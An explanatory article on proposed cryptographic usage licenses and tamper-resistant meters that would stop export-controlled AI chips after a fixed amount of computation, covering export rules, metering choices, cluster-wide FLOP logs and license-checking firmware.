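# Usage Meters and Cryptographic Deactivation for Export-Controlled AI Chips

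## Export-controlled AI chips and the idea of a usage limit

A usage limit for AI chips is a proposed technical lock that would let an exported chip do a fixed amount of work, measured by counting its own arithmetic operations, and then stop it. To resume, the chip would need a usage license, a digitally signed message that lets one chip do a stated amount of further work. The proposal grew out of export control. Its backers want a chip smuggled into a forbidden country to stop working once it uses up its permitted amount, because nobody will issue it another license. No company appears to sell an AI chip with the complete mechanism. Several of the parts are in chips on sale today, and engineers have worked out others on paper, but the institution that would issue the licenses is so far only an idea.

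### The chips and the rules

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. These chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which researchers began using to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Training consists mostly of multiplications and additions over very large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does many of them at once. Each such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the work it has done is measured in total FLOP. The export rules classify chips by speed, while the proposed lock would count total FLOP.

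AI chips appeal to regulators because they are physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas sellers can withhold chips, inspectors can detect large data centers, and computing power is measurable. Only a few firms can make the chips. Regulation would also need to cover only a small share of all chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, though a leading developer may train on more than 100,000 H100s.

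Since October 2022, American companies have typically needed an export license (government permission to ship a controlled item abroad) to sell chips above certain technical thresholds to China, Hong Kong or Macau, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. The rules' main purpose, according to O'Gara and colleagues, is to limit adversaries' military and surveillance uses of the chips.

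Two classification numbers recur in this debate. Compute Law Blog explains that ECCN 3A090 (the letters stand for Export Control Classification Number) covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip performs, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. A chip that performs 500 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000, about the same as an H100. The formula does not account for what the chip is used to compute or who it is used for.

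BIS has repeatedly rewritten the rules. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, that wording did not expressly cover a Chinese company renting time on chips in a country such as Malaysia, and a rental trade developed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a worldwide export license requirement, which the next administration declined to enforce. In January 2026 the government made it possible again to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) counts among Washington's mixed signals. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, adds export license requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries,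 and restricts exports to data centers that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### After the sale

An export license controls whether a chip can be shipped abroad, but the chip then works for years, and BIS can see little of what happens to it in that time. Reuters's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) quotes Tim Fist, then director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress think tank, as saying that the bureau "has no idea" which chips overseas to investigate first. Nvidia said publicly at the time that it could not track its products after sale. It has since introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to monitor their own chips, and confirmed that the tool can show which country the chips are in, according to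 Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia did not say whether the tool would help against smuggling.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, likes to illustrate the problem with a story about a data center in Singapore. As he told it in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk to AI safety researchers (Foster, 2025), Nvidia inspected the site, found everything in order, and returned a week or two later to an empty building. The story is an anecdote, and Foster named no company other than Nvidia, but it shows why an inspection, like an export license, becomes outdated.

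Finding the missing chips would solve only part of the problem. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* points out that export controls do not reduce a smuggled chip's performance. According to Infobae, the main bill now before Congress would establish where chips are but would not give anyone a way to disable them.

Governments can respond by widening the controls to every country through which chips might leak. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argue in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that far-reaching controls hurt American chip firms, alienate partner countries and are hard to enforce. They propose enforcing the controls partly on the chip itself.

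### Count, stop, request, check, resume

Suppose a chip arrives at a data center in Malaysia with a license that allows it to perform another 10²¹ FLOP. A meter counts the chip's work and subtracts it from this allowance. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly an H100's peak speed, the allowance lasts about eleven and a half days of continuous running. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or drops to a much lower speed. The operator then requests a new license from the authorizer, the body that holds the signing keys. If the authorizer is satisfied that the chip's use still complies with its terms, it signs and returns one. The chip checks the signature, adds the new allowance, and resumes. The operator can avoid a pause by requesting a new license well before the allowance runs out.

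The amounts are invented, but they illustrate the scale. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would use 100,000 such allowances, so nobody could complete one with a few leftover licenses.

None of this requires a live connection. The request and the license are short messages that someone could carry into an isolated data center on a memory stick, which is why the literature calls the scheme offline licensing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it this way, with a national regulator or treaty body setting FLOP quotas that chips exhaust and operators must renew. The usage license is data that the chip reads, and it is legally separate from the export license, although an authorizer could make one depend on the other.

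This design helps enforcement because a chip stops working by default when its license isn't renewed. No one has to find a stolen chip and send it a shutdown order. But the authorizer needs some reason to withhold the license. If it renews the license for every operator who asks, smugglers can get renewals too.

### Signatures, fuses and firmware

The person with the strongest motive to defeat the lock has physical access to the chip. Most of the field's technical terms refer to defenses against specific tricks this person might try.

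The simplest way to cheat is to forge a license, which digital signatures prevent. The authorizer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key *sk* that it keeps secret and a public key *pk* that it can share. To sign a message *m*, it computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). A chip that holds *pk* then computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "true" only when *s* matches both *m* and *sk*. Changing one digit of *m*, for instance to enlarge the allowance, makes the check fail, and producing a valid *s* without *sk* would take an infeasible amount of computation. Dissecting the chip to read *pk* does not help an attacker forge a license.

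An attacker might do better to overwrite *pk* with his own public key and then sign his own licenses. So the chip must keep *pk* where no one can alter it, such as in one-time-writable fuses. These are microscopic elements on the chip that an electrical pulse changes permanently, so a bit can go from 0 to 1 but never back. Manufacturers use them for small pieces of data that should outlast any software, such as a device's identity number, a fingerprint of a public key, or the oldest firmware version that the chip may run.

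An owner could also misuse a genuine license by loading it more than once or on more than one chip. Including the chip's identity number in the license prevents its use on other chips. To prevent reuse on the same chip, the chip can include a nonce, a random number used only once, in each license request and accept only a license that contains the same number. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) uses this method, with a hardware source of random numbers. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design*, instead numbers the licenses in sequence, and the chip rejects old numbers.

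The license check is part of the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs its internal controllers underneath anything the user installs. An owner who could load firmware with the check deleted could evade the limit, however strong the signatures were. Secure boot prevents this. When the chip starts, a small program fixed in the hardware verifies the maker's signature on the firmware before running it. An old version may have a genuine signature and a known flaw, so the chip also needs rollback protection, which stops it from starting with firmware older than a set version. Owners must not be able to bypass either protection. Foster told his audience that Nvidia's public documents "sort of go both ways" on whether a debug mode can bypass secure boot, and that exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode.

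In attestation, the chip instead uses its own private key to sign a report about its identity, firmware or state, which an outsider can verify remotely. Unlike *pk*, this key must stay secret. In discussing location checks, O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who extracts the key can load it into another device, which can then respond in place of the original.

AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary features, according to a CNAS report. Apple uses them to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to verify that chips in its data centers have not been compromised. According to the same report, the commercial versions are generally not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access.

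### Two counters

An odometer on a chip does what it does in a car: it records total work since manufacture and only ever counts up. An allowance counts down to zero and goes up again with each license. They are easy to confuse because one can derive either from the other. Let *T* be the odometer reading. If the authorizer grants *G* FLOP when the odometer stands at *T*₀, the allowance at any later moment is

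*A* = *T*₀ + *G* − *T*

and the chip stops when *A* reaches zero. With *T*₀ = 5 × 10²¹ and *G* = 10²¹, it stops at an odometer reading of 6 × 10²¹.

Stopping a chip doesn't require an odometer. Petrie's usage meter, which counts down, is enough. But a countdown keeps no history, whereas an odometer records the total work done, which the authorizer can audit. That total should never exceed the sum of all the allowances granted, so a higher reading in an attested report means that something has broken or someone has cheated. An odometer also permits a license of the form "run until the reading is 6 × 10²¹", which grants no extra use if the owner loads it repeatedly.

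A usage limit depends on an odometer, a counter that cannot go backwards even if someone cuts the power. This is difficult to build because the count must be stored in non-volatile memory, and a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would soon use up any practical number of fuses if it burned one for each small increment.

### How determined is the attacker?

How secure the mechanism must be depends on who is trying to get around it. CNAS calls anyone who tries an "adversary", whether a hostile state or a company dodging a regulation, and distinguishes three contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

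The last two differ in whether the owner fears discovery, and the cheaper defenses depend on that fear. A tamper-evident chip, on which any interference leaves a permanent mark, deters an owner who expects an inspector and has something to lose, but does nothing against an owner whom no inspector will ever visit. For that case CNAS wants tamper-proof hardware, which resists the interference itself, and treats it as work for later generations of chips. In the meantime, CNAS would use firmware updates as an extra precaution on exports already planned for countries with a high risk of diversion (the movement of chips to a place or user that their export terms forbid). It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical effort to achieve adequate hardware security.

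Smuggling complicates this scheme because it can quickly move a chip from one category of adversary to another. A reseller in Southeast Asia who hopes to keep buying from Nvidia is at most a covert adversary. Once the servers are in China, their operator may have no relationship with the seller to protect and may have access to a state laboratory. Designers therefore have to plan for the second owner before the chip is first sold.

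O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of chip security developed to protect users' secrets from outsiders. With a usage limit, the potential attacker is the user.

### From pirated circuits to AI chips

The idea of locking a chip until someone sends it a key is older than the export controls, and was originally meant to guard against the factory that made the chip. *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) addresses the problem of a designer who orders chips from an untrusted foundry. The foundry has the masks, so it can make extra copies at little cost and sell them. Earlier metering schemes helped to detect these copies by giving each chip a unique identity, while the 2007 scheme was meant to make the copies useless.

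The method works on the chip's control logic, which can be described as a set of states with rules for moving between them (a finite state machine). A design with *m* states stores its current state in *k* one-bit memory cells, which can represent 2ᵏ states. The designer chooses *k* so that 2ᵏ is far larger than *m* and fills the surplus with added states. The paper's small example has five working states out of 32 possible ones, leaving 27 extra. Tiny manufacturing variations determine the state in which each chip powers up, and with enough added states, this will almost certainly not be a working state. The foundry can read out the starting state, but only the designer knows the sequence of inputs that leads from there to normal operation, and the effort needed to guess it grows exponentially. Alkabani and Koushanfar also added "black hole" states to allow remote disabling. They implemented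 the method on standard benchmark circuits and reported low overhead in power, delay and area.

Metering resembles a usage limit in that each chip stays locked until a remote party supplies a key made for it. But the metering literature is mainly about how many chips a factory has made. The key unlocks the chip only once, at activation, and the lock is not designed to guard against the paying customer. Intel On Demand, a related commercial system, sells customers licenses that unlock particular functions of a processor they already own. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in use.

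Two publications applied the idea of a usage limit to AI chips in January 2024, a few months after the Commerce Department asked for public comment on on-chip governance. The CNAS report, published on January 8, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating without valid firmware and, where required, an up-to-date "operating license" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues published the same month by RAND, a research institute, divided offline licensing into a license, a meter, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip. Later authors have kept this division.

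Petrie followed in April 2024 with a minimal version that could be delivered as a firmware update, and estimated that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support it within a year. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the lock into the hardware, using security blocks that keep essential logic from working without a recent valid license. Both proposals are still at the design stage.

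In Congress, Foster wants a slightly different scheme, in which chips have time-limited licenses, perhaps renewed every six months. Each chip would check a trusted timer at startup and would not run if its license had lapsed. This requires a clock that the owner cannot tamper with, and it treats a chip that has sat idle for six months the same as one that has trained models day and night. A limit on how much work a chip does would instead require a trustworthy meter and a decision about what the meter should count.

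## Choosing what the chip counts

AI regulations mostly measure compute in FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. Developers supply the figure themselves, and neither the EU, Britain nor the United States has set up a technical way to check it. A usage license stated in FLOP would use the same unit as these regulations. But FLOP are awkward to count on a modern chip because the total depends on which arithmetic the meter includes, and designers have considered several substitutes.

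### What each measure tracks

A FLOP meter comes closest to measuring the work of training, but it doesn't count integer arithmetic. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations a second for 8-bit integers, the same as for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so an owner who could move his work to integers would use up none of an allowance that counts only floating-point operations. The total also doesn't show what the chip was used for, since a chip can do 10²¹ FLOP training a chatbot or forecasting the weather.

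Clock cycles are the ticks that keep a chip's circuits in step, a billion or more each second. A count of cycles depends on how long the chip has been running and how fast its clock was, but not on how much it computed on each tick. A cycle spent waiting for data counts the same as one in which every arithmetic unit is busy.

The total number of instructions is an unreliable measure of training, because one instruction can be a single addition or a command to multiply two blocks of numbers. The same training run can produce a high or a low count, depending on how the software packages the work. Instruction counts are more useful in a ratio. Ansari reports that the ratio of multiply-accumulate operations to total instructions helps distinguish AI work from other computing.

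Memory transfers are the bytes that move between the processor and the high-bandwidth memory beside it. According to O'Gara and colleagues, they track a model's weights (its learned numbers), its intermediate results and its batches of data. They can be a very misleading measure of arithmetic. An H100 moves at most 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so to run at its full dense 16-bit speed it must do about 295 FLOP for every byte it fetches. Well-tuned training can come near that ratio. A chatbot answering one user has to read every weight to produce each word or part of a word, so it does only about one FLOP per byte. A memory meter would therefore record hundreds of times more usage per FLOP for the chatbot than for the training. It would also miss data that the chip reuses from its cache, the small fast memory on the processor.

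Traffic between chips shows whether a chip is part of a larger job. Chips training a big model constantly exchange results, and an H100's NVLink connection to its neighbors carries up to 900 GB a second. A meter on this traffic doesn't count anything a chip does alone, including any amount of work on a model that fits into its 80 GB of memory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using such a meter instead to check that a cluster stays within an agreed bandwidth.

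Elapsed time is the easiest measure to explain to a lawyer. It can mean either the time since the license was issued or the time the chip has spent switched on. Foster's six-month licenses use the first version, which runs down even while a chip is idle. Owners cannot stockpile licenses that expire on a fixed date, which is an advantage over every measure of work. Neither version measures how hard the chip works.

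### Why Petrie counts clock cycles

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, chose clock cycles for his firmware design, which all AI chips can track. Clock cycles are the closest stand-in for time in use, which is simple to write rules about. A chip probably has several hardware clocks, and the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. Petrie did not need a finer measure because his goal was to switch chips on or off.

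Proposals disagree about whether to count clock cycles or FLOP mostly because they want the license to do different things. If a smuggled chip needs a new license every week, it is equally useless to the smuggler whether the chip measures the week in cycles or FLOP. The chip needs to count FLOP when the authorizer wants the license to limit what somebody can train.

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days, at two billion cycles a second. In that time an H100 could do about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it ran 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed, and almost 10²¹ if it ran 8-bit arithmetic at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues relay Petrie's view that cycles are an effective proxy for the operations used in training, but that is true only if a fivefold difference in operations for the same number of cycles is acceptable.

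### What counts as one operation

Neural networks often tolerate rounded numbers, and a chip can multiply numbers with fewer bits faster. The H100's rated speed therefore depends on the number format. It also depends on sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when a network's weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. The rated speed with sparsity includes the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. In the H100 data sheet, NVIDIA (2024) gives most rates with sparsity and states that they are half as high without it. When it introduced the chip, NVIDIA (2022) gave preliminary 16-bit rates of 1,000 trillion operations a second without sparsity and 2,000 trillion with it.

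The table uses the later specifications for the SXM version of the H100. Its last column shows how long an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP would last at 40% of the dense rate.

| Format | Listed rate (trillion/s) | Dense rate (trillion/s) | Life of 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 67 | 67 | 432 days |
| TF32, tensor cores | 989 (sparse) | about 495 | 58 days |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 (sparse) | about 989 | 29 days |
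| 8-bit floating point, tensor cores | 3,958 (sparse) | 1,979 | 15 days |
| 8-bit integer, tensor cores | 3,958 (sparse) | 1,979 | unlimited, if the meter counts only floating point |

The data sheet is easy to misread because it lists the 16-bit rate only with sparsity, as 1,979. The dense rate is half that, the familiar 989. The sheet does show 989 beside TF32, a format NVIDIA offers for single-precision work, but that figure includes sparsity. Anyone who took 1,979 as the dense 16-bit rate would set every allowance twice as high as it should be.

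Tensor cores are units built for matrix multiplication. A meter that counts only their operations would miss work done on the chip's ordinary cores. Those cores run at about a fifteenth of the tensor cores' dense 16-bit speed, but a smuggler with thousands of chips might accept that.

A specification for a FLOP meter has to settle whether skipped multiplications count, whether integer operations count, and how much an 8-bit operation counts relative to a 16-bit one. The meter could weight each operation by its length in bits, as the export formula for total processing performance does. An H100 would then use up its allowance at the same rate in either of the two main training formats, since 989.5 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both equal 15,832. But the weighted total would no longer be in the AI Act's unit, and the authorizer could not convert it back without knowing how much of the work used each format.

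The meter has to record the number format of each operation as it happens, rather than once at the start of a job. This is because the H100's transformer engine, a combination of hardware and software for training language models, switches between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation layer by layer.

### From performance counter to secure meter

The H100 already counts most of these things. Ansari, drawing on RAND's analysis, lists on-device counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe (the chip's link to the host computer). Programmers use such performance counters to find out why their code is slow, so it makes sense that users can control them and reset them to zero before each test. A usage limit, however, needs a counter that the chip's owner cannot reset.

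Privacy creates a second difficulty. The H100 has a confidential computing mode, which encrypts a customer's data so that the data center's operator cannot read it. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that the chip disables its performance counters in the full version of this mode because someone could use them to infer what the customer is running. A separate developer mode turns them back on. A lock that relied on the existing counters would therefore need its own protected way to read them. It should probably release only coarse totals, since one figure a month reveals much less about a workload than a reading every second.

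According to O'Gara and colleagues, a secure meter should count arithmetic operations, tensor core use, total instructions, memory transfers and transfers off the chip. Users must not be able to control or reset its values, except in permitted circumstances such as a license renewal. The meter must also send its readings securely to other protected parts of the chip, so that an attested report comes from the right chip with unaltered figures. O'Gara and colleagues treat all of this as research still to be done, including how to adapt the existing counters.

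The reading also has to survive a power cut. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out if written too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the running count in fast ordinary memory, copying it to flash about once an hour, and adding a capacitor with enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. They would use fuses only for rare events, such as activating a license.

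If an attacker disabled the capacitor and cut the power every 59 minutes, the chip would lose each hour's count before saving it, and the odometer would never move. Another suggested fix, rounding the count up each time the chip boots, would prevent this if the chip added the most work it could have done in an hour. For an H100 at 8-bit precision, that is about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so an honest owner with an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP would lose 0.7% of it at every restart. This loss seems tolerable for a data center that seldom restarts its machines.

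Ansari classifies on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He considers repurposed performance counters the cheapest approach but the weakest against a hostile owner, and would use them for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate. An exporter worried about smuggling can't count on the chip's owner to cooperate.

### Comparing one meter with another

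Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to interfere with the wires that carry a meter's signals. Petrie doesn't think designers can prevent this in general, but they can make it harder by taking several readings and checking that they agree. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip with several meters would let regulators change what they limit if AI development methods changed.

Power is a useful second measurement because it is hard to falsify without altering the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes it as a cross-check in flexHEG, a design for hardware that would let AI developers prove how their chips have been used. The paper mentions an existing prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, so at least one part of a metering system has been built.

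It is less clear what a mismatch between energy use and reported FLOP would prove. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or 16.8 kilowatt-hours over a day. If it uses that much and reports almost no FLOP, somebody may have cut a wire, or the chip may have spent the day on work limited by memory speed. A memory meter would help distinguish the two cases, but it would add another signal to protect. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm when used to detect AI training. Clocks are easier to compare because the designer knows how they should run relative to each other, which also favors Petrie's choice.

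Petrie argues that a failed check must carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance, since otherwise an attacker could keep trying. Lawful owners would face the same penalty whenever a check failed by mistake. If each chip raised one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have two or three a day, and each could stop a chip in the middle of a training run. So the checks must tolerate unusual but legitimate work, which lets an attacker under-report usage a little.

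### One chip's month and a cluster's total

Consider an H100 that does dense 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak rate. The 40% is an assumption. Real chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data and for one another. In a day of 86,400 seconds, the chip does

989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

and an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP lasts

10²¹ ÷ (3.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29 days.

The allowance would last 39 days at 30% utilization and about 23 days at 50%. Roughly a month looks reasonable for a scheme meant to stop smuggled chips.

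A per-chip limit does not cap a training run, because a run can use many chips. If 10,000 of these chips run in one building for 29 days, each stays within its limit, but together they do 10,000 × 10²¹ = 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act's threshold. With 100,000 chips, the scale at which leading developers train, reaching the same total takes less than three days and uses a tenth of each chip's allowance.

Smaller allowances would not fix this. To keep 100,000 chips below 10²⁵ FLOP, the authorizer would have to grant each chip less than 10²⁰ FLOP, which is under three days of computing, and the cap would last only until the first renewal. A research group with a hundred chips would have to renew just as often, though it would need eight years to reach the threshold. Anyone who diverts 10,000 chips in violation of export controls, each with an unused allowance of 10²¹ FLOP, can finish one training run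 of 10²⁵ FLOP before the chips stop working.

### Counting across a cluster

Capping a training run requires a count that follows the computation from chip to chip, because ordinary bookkeeping is easy to cheat. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a developer with its own data center claims to spend 80% of its computing on inference (running finished models) and 20% on training, but is using the whole site to train one model. The developer could also report one long run as several unrelated ones.

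Their alternative is to attach a record of past work to the data itself. It depends on the Interlock, a part of the flexHEG design through which all data must pass when it enters or leaves an accelerator. They sketch the method in four steps:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off, for long enough to clear its memory, and on again.
2. The Interlock creates a new session ID and sets the FLOP counter for that session to zero.
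3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the Interlock puts its whole log in front of the data. The log lists every session it knows of and the FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. Where both logs contain a session, it keeps the higher count.

If *Lᵢ*(*s*) is the count that accelerator *i* holds for session *s*, then on receiving data from accelerator *j* it sets

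*Lᵢ*(*s*) = max(*Lᵢ*(*s*), *Lⱼ*(*s*)) for every *s*

and the total work that could have influenced its data is the sum of *Lᵢ*(*s*) over all sessions.

Keeping the sessions separate prevents double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, accelerator A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each accelerator kept only one running total, B would report 3,000, A would add this to its own 2,000, and the tally would be 5,000. With separate entries, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct 3,000. Taking the maximum of two readings for a session is safe because each counter only rises, so the higher reading already includes the lower.

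The log stores a 16-byte session ID and a 12-byte FLOP count for each accelerator, so a cluster of a million needs about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. It would matter more for short messages, because a network controller that handles 100 GB a second would need 0.3 milliseconds just to send the log. They suggest that intermediate nodes could combine the counts for groups of accelerators if necessary.

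An accelerator that streams its results might keep computing after the Interlock has sent the log, and the extra work could affect data that is still being sent. The Interlock would therefore add a margin to the count in advance and halt the stream if the accelerator exceeded that margin. Incoming data would wait until the stream had finished. The margin would not build up as data passes around the cluster, because each receiver keeps the highest count reported for a session instead of adding the reports together.

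The method still depends on a trustworthy count from each chip. Petrie and Aarne assume that the Interlock can get this count from performance counters, the code the chip executes, or an estimate based on power use, so all the difficulties of metering a single chip remain. They also point out that the log may not capture work toward messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic reasoning examples for training.

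### Earlier work hidden in "external data"

Every training run takes in outside data, whether a fixed collection of text or messages from users, and this data has no FLOP log. A developer could stop a run just below its limit, save the partly trained model, and load it into a new run as if it were ordinary training data. The new run's log would start at zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering".

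Two proposed defenses start with the Interlock recording the amount of incoming data and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. One is an audit, in which an inspector examines the data, perhaps by tracing random samples to their sources, and signs a statement that the data with this hash came from humans. The other is a delay, in which the Interlock accepts data only if an auditor or a public blockchain shows that the same hash existed some time earlier.

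If the system halted each run at 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data had to be three months old, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten restarts and at least 30 months, by Petrie and Aarne's count. Ten runs actually need only nine restarts, or 27 months of waiting, but that is still a severe handicap in this field. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from splitting one job between clusters that run side by side, since such clusters need to exchange results constantly.

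A service that answers users cannot wait months, so the scheme would let in small amounts of unexplained data and log the running total. This should catch a smuggled model, because the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, far more than people type into a chat window in any short period.

Text written by an earlier model is harder to detect. Training a new model on such text, a technique known as distillation, can give it much of the earlier model's ability, and Ansari lists distillation among the ways around compute thresholds. The text can be much smaller than the model that wrote it and may look like any other web text. The hash proves only that the inspector saw the same data, so he still has to judge whether a person wrote it.

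## How a chip checks and uses up a license

A license sets how much work a chip is permitted to do, and the chip compares its running total with that amount, however it measures its work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes how the chip uses the license. He presents the design as a best guess. It has not been built and is not tied to any one company's chip.

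### The license and its four checks

A license in this design is a small file containing the device ID of one chip, a license ID, the number of clock cycles the chip may run, and the authorizer's signature over the other three. It has no expiry date and no conditions on where or why the chip is used, though the authorizer may consider such things before signing.

After secure boot, the chip looks in its local storage for a license and accepts it only if all of these are true:

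1. The device ID in the license matches the chip's own.
2. The license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has already used.
3. The number of cycles is reasonable.
4. The signature matches the contents of the license and the authorizer's public key.

The device ID must be unique and very hard to alter. If an owner could give a thousand chips the same ID, he could run them all on one license. He must be able to read the ID to request a license for that chip. For a chip that has secure memory but no ID, Petrie suggests generating a random ID and storing it there.

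Each new license must have a higher ID than the last one the chip used, as Petrie requires. O'Gara and colleagues, summarizing Petrie's scheme, describe a chip that rejects any ID lower than the last one. Taken literally, that rule would let an owner reload his latest license forever, because its ID would equal the last one used.

A valid signature doesn't show that the authorizer entered the right number of cycles, so the chip checks the number too. Petrie's example of an unreasonable allowance is a negative one, which badly written firmware could misread as a very large positive number. A 64-bit −1 would become about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cycles, enough for more than 340 years at 1.7 GHz.

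For the signature check, Petrie puts the authorizer's public key inside the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from changes. If someone stole the matching private key, the manufacturer could replace the public key through a firmware update. However, anyone else able to sign firmware could also replace it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes wiring the public key permanently into the circuit, which prevents both kinds of replacement.

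### Recording, counting down and asking again

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
at startup, and whenever allowance reaches 0:
    halt computation
    repeat until computation resumes:
        for each stored license L, lowest license_id first:
            if Verify(pk, L.contents, L.signature)
               and L.device_id == my_device_id
               and L.license_id > last_used_id
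               and 0 < L.cycles <= max_cycles:
                   last_used_id = L.license_id     (in secure memory)
                   allowance = allowance + L.cycles
                   resume computation and stop searching
        if no license passed: report an error and request more

while computing:
    subtract the elapsed clock cycles from allowance
```

The upper limit on cycles and the rule of starting with the lowest license ID are additions to Petrie's outline. Without the ordering rule, a chip that used license 12 before license 11 would reject 11 from then on, and the owner would lose that license.

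The chip records the license as used before it adds the allowance. If it added the allowance first, an owner could cut the power before the chip recorded the license as used, then load the same license again. Petrie's order prevents this, but an honest owner can lose a whole license if the power fails between the two steps.

Firmware would probably subtract cycles in batches, for example by reading a hardware counter once a second. At 1.7 GHz, the chip would then overrun its allowance by at most 1.7 billion cycles, which is negligible. Petrie is more concerned that an owner might use the chip without triggering the comparison. He would tie the comparison to operations that the chip must perform often and that are hard to disable.

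If the chip has another valid license stored when the allowance runs out, it can continue almost without pause, so Petrie would ideally let it store several. Otherwise, it displays an error message and computes nothing until the owner supplies a valid license.

At an assumed clock speed of 1.7 GHz, Petrie's sample license of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

of continuous running. A chip in constant use would need about 54 of these licenses a year. For 100,000 chips, the authorizer would have to sign one every six seconds on average, day and night. Signing at that rate is easy for a computer, but nobody could review each request by hand. O'Gara and colleagues list the right size for a license as an open question. Smaller licenses make an unapproved chip stop sooner, but lawful owners have to renew more often.

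### What the owner loses at power-off

Switching the chip off destroys any unused allowance. An owner who loads the sample license and restarts the chip two days later loses the remaining 4.8 days and cannot load the license again, because the chip has recorded it as used.

If the chip saved its remaining allowance in flash memory, an owner with access to the flash could carry out a replay attack by copying the contents while the allowance was high and writing them back when it was low. Signing the saved record would not prevent this, because the old copy also has a genuine signature. To preserve the allowance safely across restarts, Petrie says, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but outsiders cannot. An odometer that survives power cuts would also solve the problem, because a license to run up to a fixed reading loses nothing at a restart.

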